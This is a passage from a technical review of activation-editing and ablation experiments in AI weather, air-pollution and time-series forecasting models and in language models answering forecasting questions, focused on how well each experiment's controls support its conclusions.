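They then set a grid-locked feature to zero at every step of a 48-hour forecast and compared the predicted 500 hPa height with ERA5 over the whole globe. The six start dates were about two months apart, to cover the seasons, and all fell in 2020, which is outside the training years. Removing one of the features raised the root-mean-square error by an average of 1.50 m, or 19 per cent of the baseline error, which implies a rise from about 7.9 to 9.4 m. Removing a feature that covers a comparable area but follows land instead of the mesh added almost no error.

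A feature can therefore be causally important without having a physical meaning. But many grid-locked features, especially those active over smaller areas, had less effect when removed, and the effects differed between weather variables.

It is less clear what the feature does, because setting it to zero removes its constant level as well as its changes with the weather. The autoencoder has one constant vector, $b$, for all nodes. If well-connected nodes differ from the others by a fixed amount, a grid-locked feature may encode that difference. Setting the feature to zero would then remove the difference and make the forecast worse, even if the feature carried no information about that day's weather.

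Replacing the feature with its average at each node would distinguish these possibilities. If the extra error disappeared, GraphCast would depend only on the feature's constant level. If most of the 1.50 m remained, it would depend on the feature's variation too. The control also leaves some doubt, because Gu and Last matched it on coverage and mesh connections but not on strength, so one ablation may have been a larger edit than the other.

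They suggest that grid-locked features might carry local signals to distant regions. If so, removing one should weaken the distant effects of a storm edit. In a preliminary test, they amplified the vorticity feature with and without grid-locked feature 2954, and removing 2954 made a negligible difference. This test doesn't support the idea, but one test on one feature can't rule it out.

### Returning storm features to normal

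For the storms, Gu and Last first set $s = 0$ inside the disk, which returns a feature to its normal level, and measured how much this reduced the predicted fall in central pressure. Over the seven storms, the median reduction was 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. Resetting the control features reduced the fall by less than 0.1 hPa.

An effect of 2.5 to 3 hPa is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The unedited forecasts in the convection and vorticity experiments should be identical, yet Haishen's pressure error is 4.87 hPa in one and 4.59 hPa in the other. When Gu and Last reran the amplified forecasts, the errors agreed to within 0.5 hPa. An effect of 0.1 hPa on a single storm would be too small to distinguish from this variation.

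The effects are still modest, which fits Liu and colleagues' measurements of how widely GraphCast's autoencoder features share information about cyclones. They calculated an effective number of features, which is 1 if a single feature accounts for the whole correspondence and grows as more features share it. It was 18.5 for position and 703 for intensity. Their intensity measure is loose, but with the information spread so widely, no single feature is likely to account for most of a storm's deepening.

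### Controls that the edit hardly changed

Editing the convection group, which consists of feature 2401 and two related features, changed the forecast pressure by 2.5 or 3.0 hPa, while editing the control features changed it by less than 0.1 hPa. Gu and Last drew the controls (features 3667, 2875 and 2850) at random from tropical features that are active about as often worldwide as the convection features, within 15 per cent. They fixed the choice before seeing any results, which prevented them from picking flattering controls. The comparison is still weaker than it looks, because the edit acts only near the storm, where the controls are about 2 per cent as active as the convection group.

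The edit depends on that level. Because $d_f$ has length one, the edit moves the activation at a node by

$$|s-1|\,\max(a_f - n_f,\ 0).$$

In the earlier example, returning the feature from 8 to its normal level of 2 moves the activation by 6. A control with 2 per cent of the feature's strength would be at 0.16, so the same formula can move the activation by at most 0.16.

If the control directions were as effective per unit length as the convection feature, an edit with 2 per cent of the length would remove about 0.05 hPa of deepening, which is consistent with the "less than 0.1" that Gu and Last found. The comparison would therefore give much the same result whether the convection direction is special or almost any direction would work as well. It does show that the editing procedure doesn't weaken storms by itself, so Gu and Last's term for it, a "locality check", is fair.

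Their other control matches the size of the edit. They drew five random directions in the 512-dimensional activation space, made them perpendicular to the convection features' directions, and gave each the same length as the convection edit at every node. They ran these only for the convection group and report no effect sizes. The vorticity feature, which gives the better results later on, has no control of equal size. Five directions are also few, since a target no different from the random directions would still have the largest effect one time in six.

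### What a fair control would need

A better control would be active in the storm and about as strong there as the target. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched controls on strength in language models. They studied features that respond to a single word and measured how much removing one lowered the model's score for that word. Each control came from the same autoencoder as its target, and its average strength when active was within a factor of two of the target's. They averaged the effect only over positions where the removed feature was active, so a control couldn't appear harmless because it was inactive. Removing the single-word features lowered the score significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 single-layer tests.

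*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also required its controls to be active and matched the size of the edits. Pushing a language model against a target group of three features led to placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. Editing one unrelated group made 54.2 per cent of outputs degenerate, compared with 4.2 per cent for the target group, but never produced a placeholder. General damage to the model therefore doesn't explain the placeholders on its own. A similar result for GraphCast would be a control edit that made the forecast much worse without deepening the storm.

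Edits of equal length can change a network's output by different amounts, because the network can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) adjusted the length of each edit to a language model until all the edits changed its output on neutral text by about the same amount, then compared their effects on the target behaviour. For GraphCast, a researcher could adjust the length of each edit until it changed forecasts for storm-free days by a set amount, then use that length on a hurricane forecast.

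They also showed how much the conclusion depends on the kind of control. They tested a direction meant to make the model less likely to agree with a user's mistakes. They built it in the usual way, by averaging the differences between activations on pairs of contrasting answers.

| Direction | Effect on the behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Target | 4.23 |
| Random, 95th percentile | 2.35 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation, 95th percentile | 3.84 |
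| Same answer pairs with the order flipped at random, 95th percentile | 4.12 |

The target clearly beat ordinary random directions, but these are nearly perpendicular to any given feature in GraphCast's activation space, so beating a few of them is a weak test. Its lead nearly disappeared against controls that resembled natural activations, and it failed the researchers' strict criterion against the flipped pairs. The flipped pairs are also flawed controls, because about a quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the target. All four that beat the target were above 0.8, so they were partly copies of it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities with the result.

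Random directions can also produce activations unlike any in a normal forecast. Gu and Last therefore included real features as well, citing *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) for this risk.

A practical test could take, say, the 100 strongest features inside each storm, edit each one separately by the same length or dose, and see where 2401 and 3316 rank by effect. With seven storms, that would take 700 four-day forecasts for one value of $s$. Liu and colleagues found intensity information widely spread, so many of the 100 features would probably be related to intensity, and unrelated controls may be scarce. That would make a high rank more informative. A middling rank would suggest that GraphCast's storms respond to many active features and that these two aren't special.

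### Amplifying features to correct weak storms

GraphCast tends to predict too little deepening in rapidly intensifying cyclones. Gu and Last cite *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) for this weakness. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency of AI models to underestimate storm strength.

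Training on squared error is one reason the forecast storms are too weak. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach either of two points, and the pressure deficit is 40 hPa at the point it reaches and 10 hPa at the other. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 25 hPa at both points, which is weaker than the storm will be at whichever point it reaches.

Gu and Last amplified each feature with values of $s$ from 1.25 to 3. They measured forecast error as the root-mean-square difference between the storm's lowest pressure in the forecast and in ERA5 during the intensification. At the best $s$ for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced this error by a median of 51 per cent, and amplifying the vorticity feature reduced it by a median of 42 per cent.

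Choosing the best $s$ requires knowing how the storm turned out, so a real forecaster couldn't do it. Gu and Last therefore also ran a leave-one-out test, in which they used the value of $s$ for each storm that gave the lowest median error over the other six. They compared the result with a standard bias correction. This correction averages the gap between ERA5 and the forecast pressure over the other six storms at each six-hour step, then adds that average to the unedited forecast. The table gives all errors in hPa, and its unedited values come from the convection runs.

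| Storm | Unedited | Convection, best $s$ | Convection, $s$ from other storms | Vorticity, $s$ from other storms | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
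| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

The benefit of the convection feature disappears in this test. Its median error is 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa without intervention. Forecasts for most storms still improve a little, but those for Haishen and Haiyan get much worse. The best value for Haishen is $s = 1.5$, but the other six storms give 2.5, which makes Haishen far too deep.

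Scaling the vorticity feature has a gentler effect. Leave-one-out selection gives $s = 3$ for every storm, all seven forecasts improve, and the median error falls to 2.54 hPa. Since 3 was the highest value tried, the best value may be higher.

Simple bias correction gives an error of 2.28 hPa and is the most accurate method for four of the seven storms. It has the advantage of fitting a separate number for each step, while the feature edit fits only $s$. But it changes only the reported pressure, whereas the feature edit also changes the wind and everything else GraphCast computes afterwards.

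Such a simple correction works because much of the error is common to all seven storms, so almost any edit that steadily deepened them would reduce it, whether or not it addressed the cause of GraphCast's weak forecasts. Ordinary cyclones would make a better test, because a correction fitted to rapidly intensifying storms would probably make many ordinary ones too deep. The feature edit might do better there, since its size depends on the feature's excess in each storm, but it might also make them too deep.

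Gu and Last also doubled the excess of the whole convection group in five Southern Hemisphere storms ($s = 2$). The forecasts improved by 5 to 70 per cent for four storms and got 9 per cent worse for Winston (2016). Using the same $s$ for every storm gives better evidence than choosing the best value for each, but they changed three features together and reported no control.

The amplified forecasts are scored on central pressure alone, and an edit could improve that while harming the track or the weather elsewhere. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a stricter procedure for language models, choosing the strength of each edit to maximise its effect on a target behaviour while limiting the loss of accuracy on three general tests, then checking the choice on new data. Only 37.5 per cent of the chosen edits met both requirements on the new data when the permitted loss was one percentage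 point, rising to 72.7 per cent at three points. A similar procedure for a forecaster could limit the increase in track error and global error, and within those limits choose the edit strength that most improves central pressure.

### What the vorticity feature means for the hurricane reading

Editing the convection feature reduces Ida's error from about 8.9 hPa to 2.59 hPa, and editing the vorticity feature reduces it to 2.54 hPa. Both edits do this by deepening the storm, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with feature 3243. So a stronger storm doesn't show that the edited feature represents hurricanes.

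It doesn't show that feature 3243 means "vorticity" either. GraphCast could represent both the hurricane itself and the spin and rising air that go with it, and all of these could affect the forecast. The "vorticity" label on 3316 is based on a correlation, so that feature might itself be part of a distributed representation of cyclones. The directions of 3243 and 3316 may also overlap, in which case editing one would partly edit the other. Calculating their cosine similarity would be an easy first check.

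Gu and Last looked at how the features interact during a forecast of Ida. They doubled the excess of the three convection features, and separately that of three low-level-spin features, leaving feature 3243 out of both groups. After 48 hours, the total strength of 3243 around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean was 163 with convection amplified and 190 with spin amplified, compared with about 115 in the unedited forecast. When they fed GraphCast the ERA5 state at every step instead of its own predictions, the total was 213.

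They link this to a stronger internal representation of the cyclone. A simpler explanation is that the edits deepened the predicted storm, GraphCast received that storm as its next input, and feature 3243, which follows hurricane strength, rose with it. The measurement can't show that the spin features drive 3243 inside the network, because eight steps of altered weather separate the first edit from the result.

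Holding the hurricane feature, 3243, at its unedited strength while amplifying the spin features would be more informative. If the storm no longer deepened, much of the effect of spin would pass through the hurricane feature in later steps. If the storm deepened as before, the spin features would affect the forecast without going through the hurricane feature.

### From GraphCast's storm to the real one

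The removal experiment shows that GraphCast's predicted deepening depends partly on the edited features, at least for these storms and at this edit size. Whether amplifying them improves the forecast depends on the choice of $s$. A feature can affect the forecast without causing its error. Gu and Last tried a more direct correction, adding the average difference between layer-8 activations when GraphCast receives ERA5 at every step and when it runs on its own predictions. The average over the other six storms reduced the error in five of seven cases, but each storm's own difference, which should have worked better, helped in only four. They consider the test inconclusive.

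Neither result establishes anything about the real atmosphere, because Gu and Last measure success against ERA5, whose lowest pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high. Suppose a real storm reaches 900 hPa, ERA5 gives 945 and GraphCast predicts 955. An edit that lowers the forecast to 945 removes all the measured error, but the forecast pressure is still 45 hPa too high.

The same problem affects the apparent failures. With the convection feature at $s = 3$, Haishen's error against ERA5 rises to 16.10 hPa because the predicted storm becomes too deep, but the forecast may be closer to the pressure Haishen actually reached. Even that match would be a poor reason to trust the edit, because GraphCast's grid is too coarse for the core of an intense cyclone and a deeper minimum doesn't mean the rest of the storm is right. Scoring the edited forecasts against the best measurements,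 as Gu and Last propose for future work, would show how often the ranking changes.

Better training data may address this more directly. Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* quotes the abstract for WeatherNext Cyclones, a newer model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global analyses. Its developers report that, for cyclones from 2023 to 2025, the model gained an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models in forecasting track, intensity and wind radii.

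## Interventions in other forecasting models

Researchers have also edited the activations of an air-pollution model, a small weather model, general time-series forecasters, and language models that answer forecasting questions. Most of these experiments lack a matched control, so the conclusions they support depend on the rest of the design. Hu and colleagues tested the air-pollution model, a version of Aurora, by changing the pollution in its input and by removing features inside it.

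### Adding nitrogen oxides to Aurora's input

This version of Aurora takes two states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and forecasts the next one. Its outputs include ozone and two nitrogen oxides, nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), which together go by the name NOx. Nitric oxide destroys ozone quickly:

$$\mathrm{NO} + \mathrm{O_3} \to \mathrm{NO_2} + \mathrm{O_2}.$$

Sunlight also drives the reverse reaction by splitting NO₂, and the freed oxygen atom forms ozone again. Where the air contains plenty of volatile organic compounds, for example from vegetation, other reactions convert NO to NO₂ without using up ozone, so extra NOx can raise ozone. Aurora has no variable for these compounds and no equations for any of the reactions.

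Hu and colleagues added 0.5, 5 or 20 parts per billion (ppb) of both nitrogen oxides to every grid cell, at all 13 pressure levels and in both input states. They ran five-day forecasts starting every 12 hours over a year and compared each with the forecast from the unchanged input.

Adding 5 ppb of NO lowered the median surface ozone by 6.1 ppb after 12 hours, and ozone fell in 89 per cent of surface cells. The direction is right, but the size is more doubtful. Each molecule of NO can destroy only one molecule of ozone in the reaction above, so the added NO accounts for at most 5 ppb of the drop. Slower reactions, such as that of NO₂ with ozone at night, might explain the rest. But in some cells the predicted ozone was negative, which no reaction can explain. Aurora's ordinary forecasts also contain negative concentrations, so the extreme input isn't the only reason for them.

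With 0.5 ppb, the response was weaker, and ozone rose over parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia. Tropical forests there emit many volatile organic compounds, so a rise is plausible. Hu and colleagues are cautious about this result because Aurora could have learned that ozone behaves differently in those places without representing the chemistry.

By 72 hours, the median ozone in the 5 ppb experiment was 0.5 ppb above the unperturbed forecast. This change of sign could be a chemical response, since NOx can produce ozone after first destroying it. However, Aurora's inputs don't include daily changes in emissions, and it may have learned to treat high NOx as evidence of a continuing source. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

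Aurora did worse on a more local test. Hu and colleagues added 100 ppb of NOx to the single column of cells nearest Beijing. Twelve hours later, NO₂ had changed across East Asia and India, and ozone had fallen over India and southern Russia. Delhi is about 3,800 kilometres from Beijing, so air would need to travel at nearly 90 metres per second to get there in 12 hours, mostly against the prevailing westerly winds. Aurora must have spread the change by some means other than transport. The ozone effects were small, at most 2.1 ppb near Beijing, but the NO₂ response kept growing and had reached the Middle East by 72 hours.

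An advantage of changing the input is that a conventional chemistry model can receive the same change. Its ozone response to the extra NOx would show how far Aurora's 6.1 ppb response is from what the reactions predict. Hu and colleagues compared Aurora's response with known chemistry in general terms but didn't run that comparison. An input test also can't identify which part of the network is responsible. Aurora might lower ozone through a feature for NOx, through one for polluted air in general, or through many features that each contribute a little.

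### Removing Aurora's largest features

To look inside, Hu and colleagues trained 48 sparse autoencoders, one for each transformer block between Aurora's encoder and its decoder. The dictionaries contain 475,136 features in all. To choose which to remove, they scored feature $f$ at token $i$ by

$$v_{f,i} = \frac{a_{f,i}^2}{\lVert h_i - b\rVert^2},$$

the feature's squared strength as a share of the squared length of the activation, measured from the autoencoder's constant vector $b$. They ranked all the features by their highest score at any token, took the top ten, and set each to zero over the whole globe for one 12-hour step.

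Removing the top-ranked feature, 2712, produced a mean absolute change of 0.84 ppb in surface ozone and 0.063 ppb in NO₂. In single cells, ozone rose by up to 24 ppb and fell by up to 16 ppb. Removing feature 2866 changed ozone by 0.82 ppb and NO₂ by 0.037 ppb.

The results are hard to interpret as chemistry. Removing either feature changed ozone, NO₂ and the other pollutants at once. For feature 2712, the ozone changes had sharp edges along coastlines and alternated between positive and negative over the oceans, apparently following air circulation.

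These ablations show that Aurora's forecast depends on the two features. An input test can't show this, because it changes thousands of features together. But the way Hu and colleagues chose the features makes it hard to conclude more. To a first approximation, the effect of an ablation is the distance it moves the activations multiplied by the forecast's sensitivity to that direction. The score $v$ measures only the distance. Setting a feature with $v = 0.81$ at some token to zero moves the activation there by 90 per cent of its length, whereas doing the same to one with $v = 0.01$ moves it by 10 per cent. Choosing the features with the highest scores therefore means choosing some of the largest edits available, and large edits tend to have large effects in any direction. The top-ranked feature also had the largest effect on both gases, which fits this explanation.

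Hu and colleagues report no control edits. They point out that the changes form connected regions instead of random speckle, but almost any edit may produce connected regions in a forecaster trained on smooth fields. Edits of the same length in random directions at each token would show how much of the 0.84 ppb and of the spatial pattern is specific to feature 2712.

A mean ablation would also help. A feature with the same high strength everywhere would score highly, even though the score is described as a share of variance, and Hu and colleagues found some features that are active over the whole globe. Setting such a feature to zero removes a constant that later layers may rely on, which may have happened with the mesh-bound feature in GraphCast.

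A researcher could also combine the input and internal tests by adding the 5 ppb of NOx again while holding one feature at its strength in the unperturbed forecast. If the median ozone then fell by 2 ppb instead of 6.1, most of the response would depend on a change in that feature. The combined test would link a specific chemical cause to a specific part of the network, which neither test does alone.

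### Gradients for Cyclone Xynthia

Testing every input by hand would take a separate forecast for each change. A gradient gives the sensitivity to all of them at once. If $J$ is some quantity in the forecast and $\Delta_k$ is a small change to input value $X_k$, then

$$J(X+\Delta) \approx J(X) + \sum_k \frac{\partial J}{\partial X_k}\,\Delta_k.$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can calculate all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network.

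CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a notice from a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego, summarises a study of Cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in February 2010. The researchers calculated how the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours into a neural forecast, depended on the initial moisture, temperature and wind. They compared these sensitivities with those from an adjoint model, which calculates them from the equations of a physics-based forecaster. The patterns were consistent, and when the researchers scaled the input changes to realistic uncertainties in the starting weather, the sizes of the responses were also close.

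That comparison is better evidence about physics than the ablations in Aurora, because a separate model provides a reference answer. But it covers only one storm and changes small enough for the linear approximation to hold. A gradient would be a poor estimate of the effect of adding 5 ppb of NOx everywhere. Agreement in the sensitivities also does not show how the network computes them.

Kasteleyn and Lucic, whose component maps of Aurora failed to separate stormy days from calm ones, also traced a forecast of the Great Storm of 1987 back to its inputs. Their method linked strong surface winds to conditions at about 150 hPa, near the top of the part of the atmosphere where weather forms. This also describes which inputs matter, but not which features connect them to the output.

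### A heatwave feature in SONNY

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) edited a feature of SONNY, a weather transformer with 20.5 million parameters that runs on a much coarser grid than GraphCast. Cheon trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on SONNY's last full-width transformer block. Each feature has its own learned curve from the encoder's output to the feature's strength, so it can stay near zero in ordinary weather and rise steeply past some threshold.

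Feature 590 is most active over western Europe, and its activation peaked on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. To test whether it affects the forecast, Cheon added its direction to the activations,

$$\tilde h = h + \delta\,d_{590},$$

with $\delta$ from 0 to 2, for the five days from 25 to 29 June. At $\delta = 2$, the 24-hour forecast for Europe was 1.42 °C warmer on average, and more than 3 °C warmer in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. The height of the 500 hPa surface changed in parallel with temperature, and sea-level pressure fell. Elsewhere the forecast hardly changed.

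Cheon interprets the joint response of temperature and 500 hPa height as a sign of a blocking anticyclone, the stalled high-pressure system that causes many heatwaves. The fall in sea-level pressure is consistent with hot ground warming the air above it, but a rise would have been just as easy to explain, because an anticyclone is a region of high pressure. The pressure response would test this interpretation only if it had been predicted before the edit.

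Temperature rose almost exactly in proportion to $\delta$ ($r^2 > 0.99$), from which Cheon concludes that the feature encodes a continuous scale of heatwave intensity. However, almost any direction would give a nearly linear response under these conditions. The edit comes after the last full-width block, so little of the network remains to make the response nonlinear. The edit is also small, adding at most 2, whereas the strengths of all the features at one location total about 111 on average.

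Because the edit in SONNY comes so late, several variables responding together is also weaker evidence. In GraphCast, eight layers after the edit could build a consistent storm around it. In SONNY, the output stage converts the added vector into temperature, height and pressure more or less directly. The response therefore shows which combination of variables the vector changes, but little computation remains after the edit to derive the consequences of a hotter Europe.

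It is less clear why the warming stayed in Europe. Cheon's formula doesn't limit the edit to a region. If the edit applied the same vector everywhere, the output stage would have had to cancel it over the rest of the globe, which a nearly linear calculation can't easily do. If the edit covered only Europe, or only the places where feature 590 was active, then its design confined the warming, and the confinement isn't evidence about the feature.

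The experiment had no control direction, such as another feature that is active over Europe in summer. Adding one at the same $\delta$ would show whether the warming is specific to feature 590. The test days also come from the heatwave that Cheon used to label the feature, so a different heatwave would be a better test. According to the abstract, steering also confirmed a typhoon feature, number 831, but the paper's steering experiments cover only feature 590.

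### Typhoon concepts that switch on a correction

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, used edits for a different purpose: to improve typhoon forecasts from Baguan, an Alibaba weather model, without making its other forecasts worse. Their method first searches for features connected with Baguan's errors, then retrains the model so that a correction applies only where those features are active.

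The search asks what small change to the features would have made a forecast right. For each of 438 typhoon cases from 2021, Ren and colleagues looked for changes $\Delta a_f$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert K\Big(b + \sum_f (a_f + \Delta a_f)\,d_f,\ r\Big) - X^{t+1}\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_f |\Delta a_f|.$$

$K$ is the part of the network after the edit, and $X^{t+1}$ is the weather that followed, according to ERA5. The last term penalises every change, and this favours changing only a few features. The search may alter only features that are already active. The features with the largest average change became the target concepts.

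Ren and colleagues then added a small trainable network, called an adapter, to layer 18. The adapter's output is combined with the activation only where at least one target concept exceeds a threshold. They tested the modified model on typhoons and hurricanes from 2022 and compared several ways of choosing the target concepts. The errors below are for minimum sea-level pressure, averaged over the western Pacific, eastern Pacific and North Atlantic.

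| Version of Baguan | Error (Pa) |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.97 |
| Adapter switched on by random features | 93.92 |
| Adapter always on | 91.35 |
| Adapter switched on by features more active in typhoons | 88.08 |
| Adapter switched on by features from the search | 86.54 |

Choosing features by correlation achieves about four-fifths of the improvement that searching by intervention does, leaving a difference of 1.54 Pa. When Ren and colleagues repeated their method with three random seeds, the average error ranged from 84.79 to 87.84 Pa, a spread of about 3 Pa. Even the worst of these runs is slightly better than the correlational choice, but the table gives only one run for that choice, so the advantage of searching by intervention isn't firmly established. An always-on adapter trained only on cyclone data did nearly as well as the correlational choice, with an error of 88.74 Pa.

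The random features may be a weak control. They give almost no improvement, but this could be because they are rarely active in typhoons, which would leave the adapter mostly off and the model close to the original. The GraphCast controls of Gu and Last had the same weakness. Random features that are active in typhoons as often as the features being tested would be a fairer control.

Better forecasts don't show that Baguan uses the chosen concepts either. In the final model, a concept determines when the correction applies, but the adapter determines what the correction is, and training can make it almost anything. A feature that marks the right places would work well for turning the correction on even if no later layer used it. The search measures an effect on the forecast, but it changes many features together and rewards any change that reduces the error.

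The concept names need similar care. A multimodal language model supplied them from each feature's activations and the surrounding weather. One target concept's label refers to the edge of the polar vortex, but the concept is active in 62 per cent of the tropical-cyclone cases. Forecasts also improved by 8.75 per cent when feature 7476, which the search had not selected, was active. The improvements for the three target concepts that Ren and colleagues describe ranged from 6.5 to 11.4 per cent.

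The improvement in the table is less than a tenth of a hectopascal. For 72-hour forecasts, Ren and colleagues report 9.3 per cent less error in pressure and 4.8 per cent less in wind.

### Steering Aurora towards stronger winds

Aurora, like GraphCast, makes tropical cyclones too weak. In a conference abstract, *Guiding the Forecast*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by editing activations. They identify internal features associated with wind speed and shift them during the forecast, leaving Aurora's weights unchanged. They report significantly smaller wind errors and equally accurate tracks, but give no figures and mention no control edits.

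Bommer and colleagues score the winds against IBTrACS, an international archive of observed cyclone tracks and intensities. This is a better reference than the one used in the GraphCast experiments, because a success would mean that the forecasts came closer to measured storms and not just to a reanalysis that shares their weakness.

Even so, a smaller error would be limited evidence about what the features represent, because a simple correction to the finished forecasts can also work very well, as it did with GraphCast. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) applied such a correction to forecasts from an ECMWF neural model. They report that the corrected forecasts of cyclone wind and pressure are competitive with the best operational forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead.

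### General time-series forecasters

Time-series foundation models learn from many kinds of data, such as electricity demand and traffic, and forecast series outside their training data. Researchers can generate artificial series with a known trend or cycle, so they can make cleaner pairs of inputs for these models than weather data provide.

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) intervened on the activations of two forecasting models, MOMENT and Chronos, in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*. They generated many constant series and many sine waves, recorded the models' activations, and subtracted the median activations for the constant series from those for the waves to get a steering vector for every token at every layer. When they added these vectors, multiplied by a strength $\delta$, while the model processed a constant series, the output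 became a wave. Vectors built from rising series produced a trend, and a mixture of the two kinds of vector produced a rising wave. MOMENT responded well at $\delta = 1$, whereas Chronos needed about 0.1.

As a demonstration of control, this is convincing, and the comparison with the unsteered output is enough to show that the edit did something. It says less about where the models represent a cycle. For a typical constant series, adding the whole difference at one layer gives

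$$h_{\text{constant}} + (M_{\text{wave}} - M_{\text{constant}}) \approx M_{\text{wave}},$$

where $M$ is the median activation. With $\delta = 1$, that is close to copying in all the activations of a wave, which would produce a wave however the model works inside. Wiliński and colleagues also made the addition at every layer, so the pushes accumulate. Editing only one token didn't produce the intended output. An informative next step would be to find the smallest set of layers and directions that still works, and compare it with random vectors of the same length.

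In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the largest T5-based version of Chronos and made 392 single-feature ablations across three layers of its encoder. Every ablation increased the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes. Mishra concludes that every feature tested is causally relevant.

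That conclusion is doubtful because of how the edit works. Mishra set a feature to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features and put the rebuilt version into Chronos, without adding back the reconstruction error. The comparison was with the original model. Writing $C$ for the score, $\hat h$ for the full reconstruction and $\hat h_{-f}$ for the reconstruction without feature $f$, the reported change is

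$$C(\hat h_{-f}) - C(h) = \big[C(\hat h_{-f}) - C(\hat h)\big] + \big[C(\hat h) - C(h)\big].$$

Only the first bracket depends on the feature. The second is the damage from using the autoencoder at all.

In Mishra's largest experiment, on 200 features in the last encoder layer, reconstruction seems to account for nearly all of the change in score. Removing a single feature changed the score by 2.37 on average and by 2.44 at most, with a standard deviation of 0.03. 200 different features are unlikely to matter by almost exactly the same amount. When Mishra removed features together, the score went from 3.59 with one feature gone to 3.58 with all 200 gone. If each removal had separately added 2.37, the score would have risen sharply. The original model's score must have been about 1.2, and the reconstruction probably raised it to about 3.6 before any feature was removed.

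Features in the middle of the encoder seem to matter, since removing 64 of them worsened the score from 2.61 to 25.32. The figures for single features there are less reliable. Removing feature 4616 alone apparently worsened the score by 38.61, which is more than the entire score after removing 64 features. These runs used only four forecast samples per series, and Mishra describes them as directional but statistically limited. Mishra also suggests that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on detecting cycles. This suggestion rests mostly on the labels of the features in this layer, and no ablation compares the two kinds of feature.

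Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, avoid this problem by comparing the forecast from the reconstruction without a feature to the forecast from the full reconstruction, which leaves only the first bracket. They also subtract the feature's contribution directly from the original activation, the same edit as MacMillan and Ouellette's with $s = 0$. If the two versions disagree, the apparent effect depends partly on the autoencoder. Liu and Xie say that they measure sensitivity to a specified intervention and do not estimate a causal effect. They train their autoencoder to preserve the forecaster's output as well as its activations, so that reconstruction changes the forecast less.

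### Language models that already know the outcome

Language models can answer forecasting questions in words, and researchers would like to score them on past events because the answers are available. But a model's training data may include those answers, which causes look-ahead bias. For example, a model asked to reason as if it were January 2021 can "predict" a 2022 takeover by recalling it.

*Forecasting With LLMs* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) looked for features connected with this behaviour in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Merchant and Levy used questions from prediction markets, where the betting odds record what people expected at the time. They counted an answer as time-aware if the model chose the market's favourite, and as look-ahead bias if it chose the eventual outcome when that had not been the favourite. They asked each question four times, kept those with four matching answers,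 and ranked features by how much more often they were active in one group than in the other.

Merchant and Levy then clamped candidate features, setting each feature's strength to a fixed value whatever the input. Clamping didn't reliably change the answers to the market questions used to find the features. They suspect that the models haven't learned the old odds, so shifting the answers away from the true outcome doesn't shift them towards the favourite.

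Merchant and Levy therefore moved to open questions, including which three firms a company would want to acquire over the next two years. Amplifying some time-awareness features reduced look-ahead bias in the answers. In answers set in January 2021, Qwen named Activision Blizzard as a target for Microsoft seven times out of eight before clamping and three times out of eight afterwards. For Viasat and Inmarsat, the count fell from five to two. These examples each involve few answers, and the average effects are shown only in charts. Merchant and Levy used only edits that left the models with at least 90 per cent of their normal scores on two general tests, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the reductions.

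Merchant and Levy tried suppressing the features associated with look-ahead bias, but none of them worked, and only one of five candidates in Gemma proved useful at all. These failures show that higher activity during biased answers was a poor guide to whether a feature could change those answers. The failed features also serve as a rough control because they went through the same procedure without producing the effect, although Merchant and Levy didn't match them to the successful features by layer or size.

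A lower bias score can be misleading. Clamping one Qwen feature lowered the score, apparently by confusing the model about the date, and Merchant and Levy classify such features as "time-confused". In the Microsoft example, Qwen's reasoning after the edit includes the later Activision deal and the fact that it was not known in January 2021, and then moves on to other firms. Activision was a plausible guess at the time, so a forecaster with no knowledge of the future might well have named it. Ruling out Activision because the deal later happened also uses information from the future, but it counts as an improvement on this measure.

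### The experiments compared

The table lists these experiments alongside the two on GraphCast. "Unedited run" means the researchers compared the edited forecast only with the unedited one.

| Model and study | Edit | Control | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette | Scale the hurricane feature, $s$ from 0.5 to 1.5 | Unedited run | Ida strengthens as $s$ rises | The forecast depends on the feature; its label remains open |
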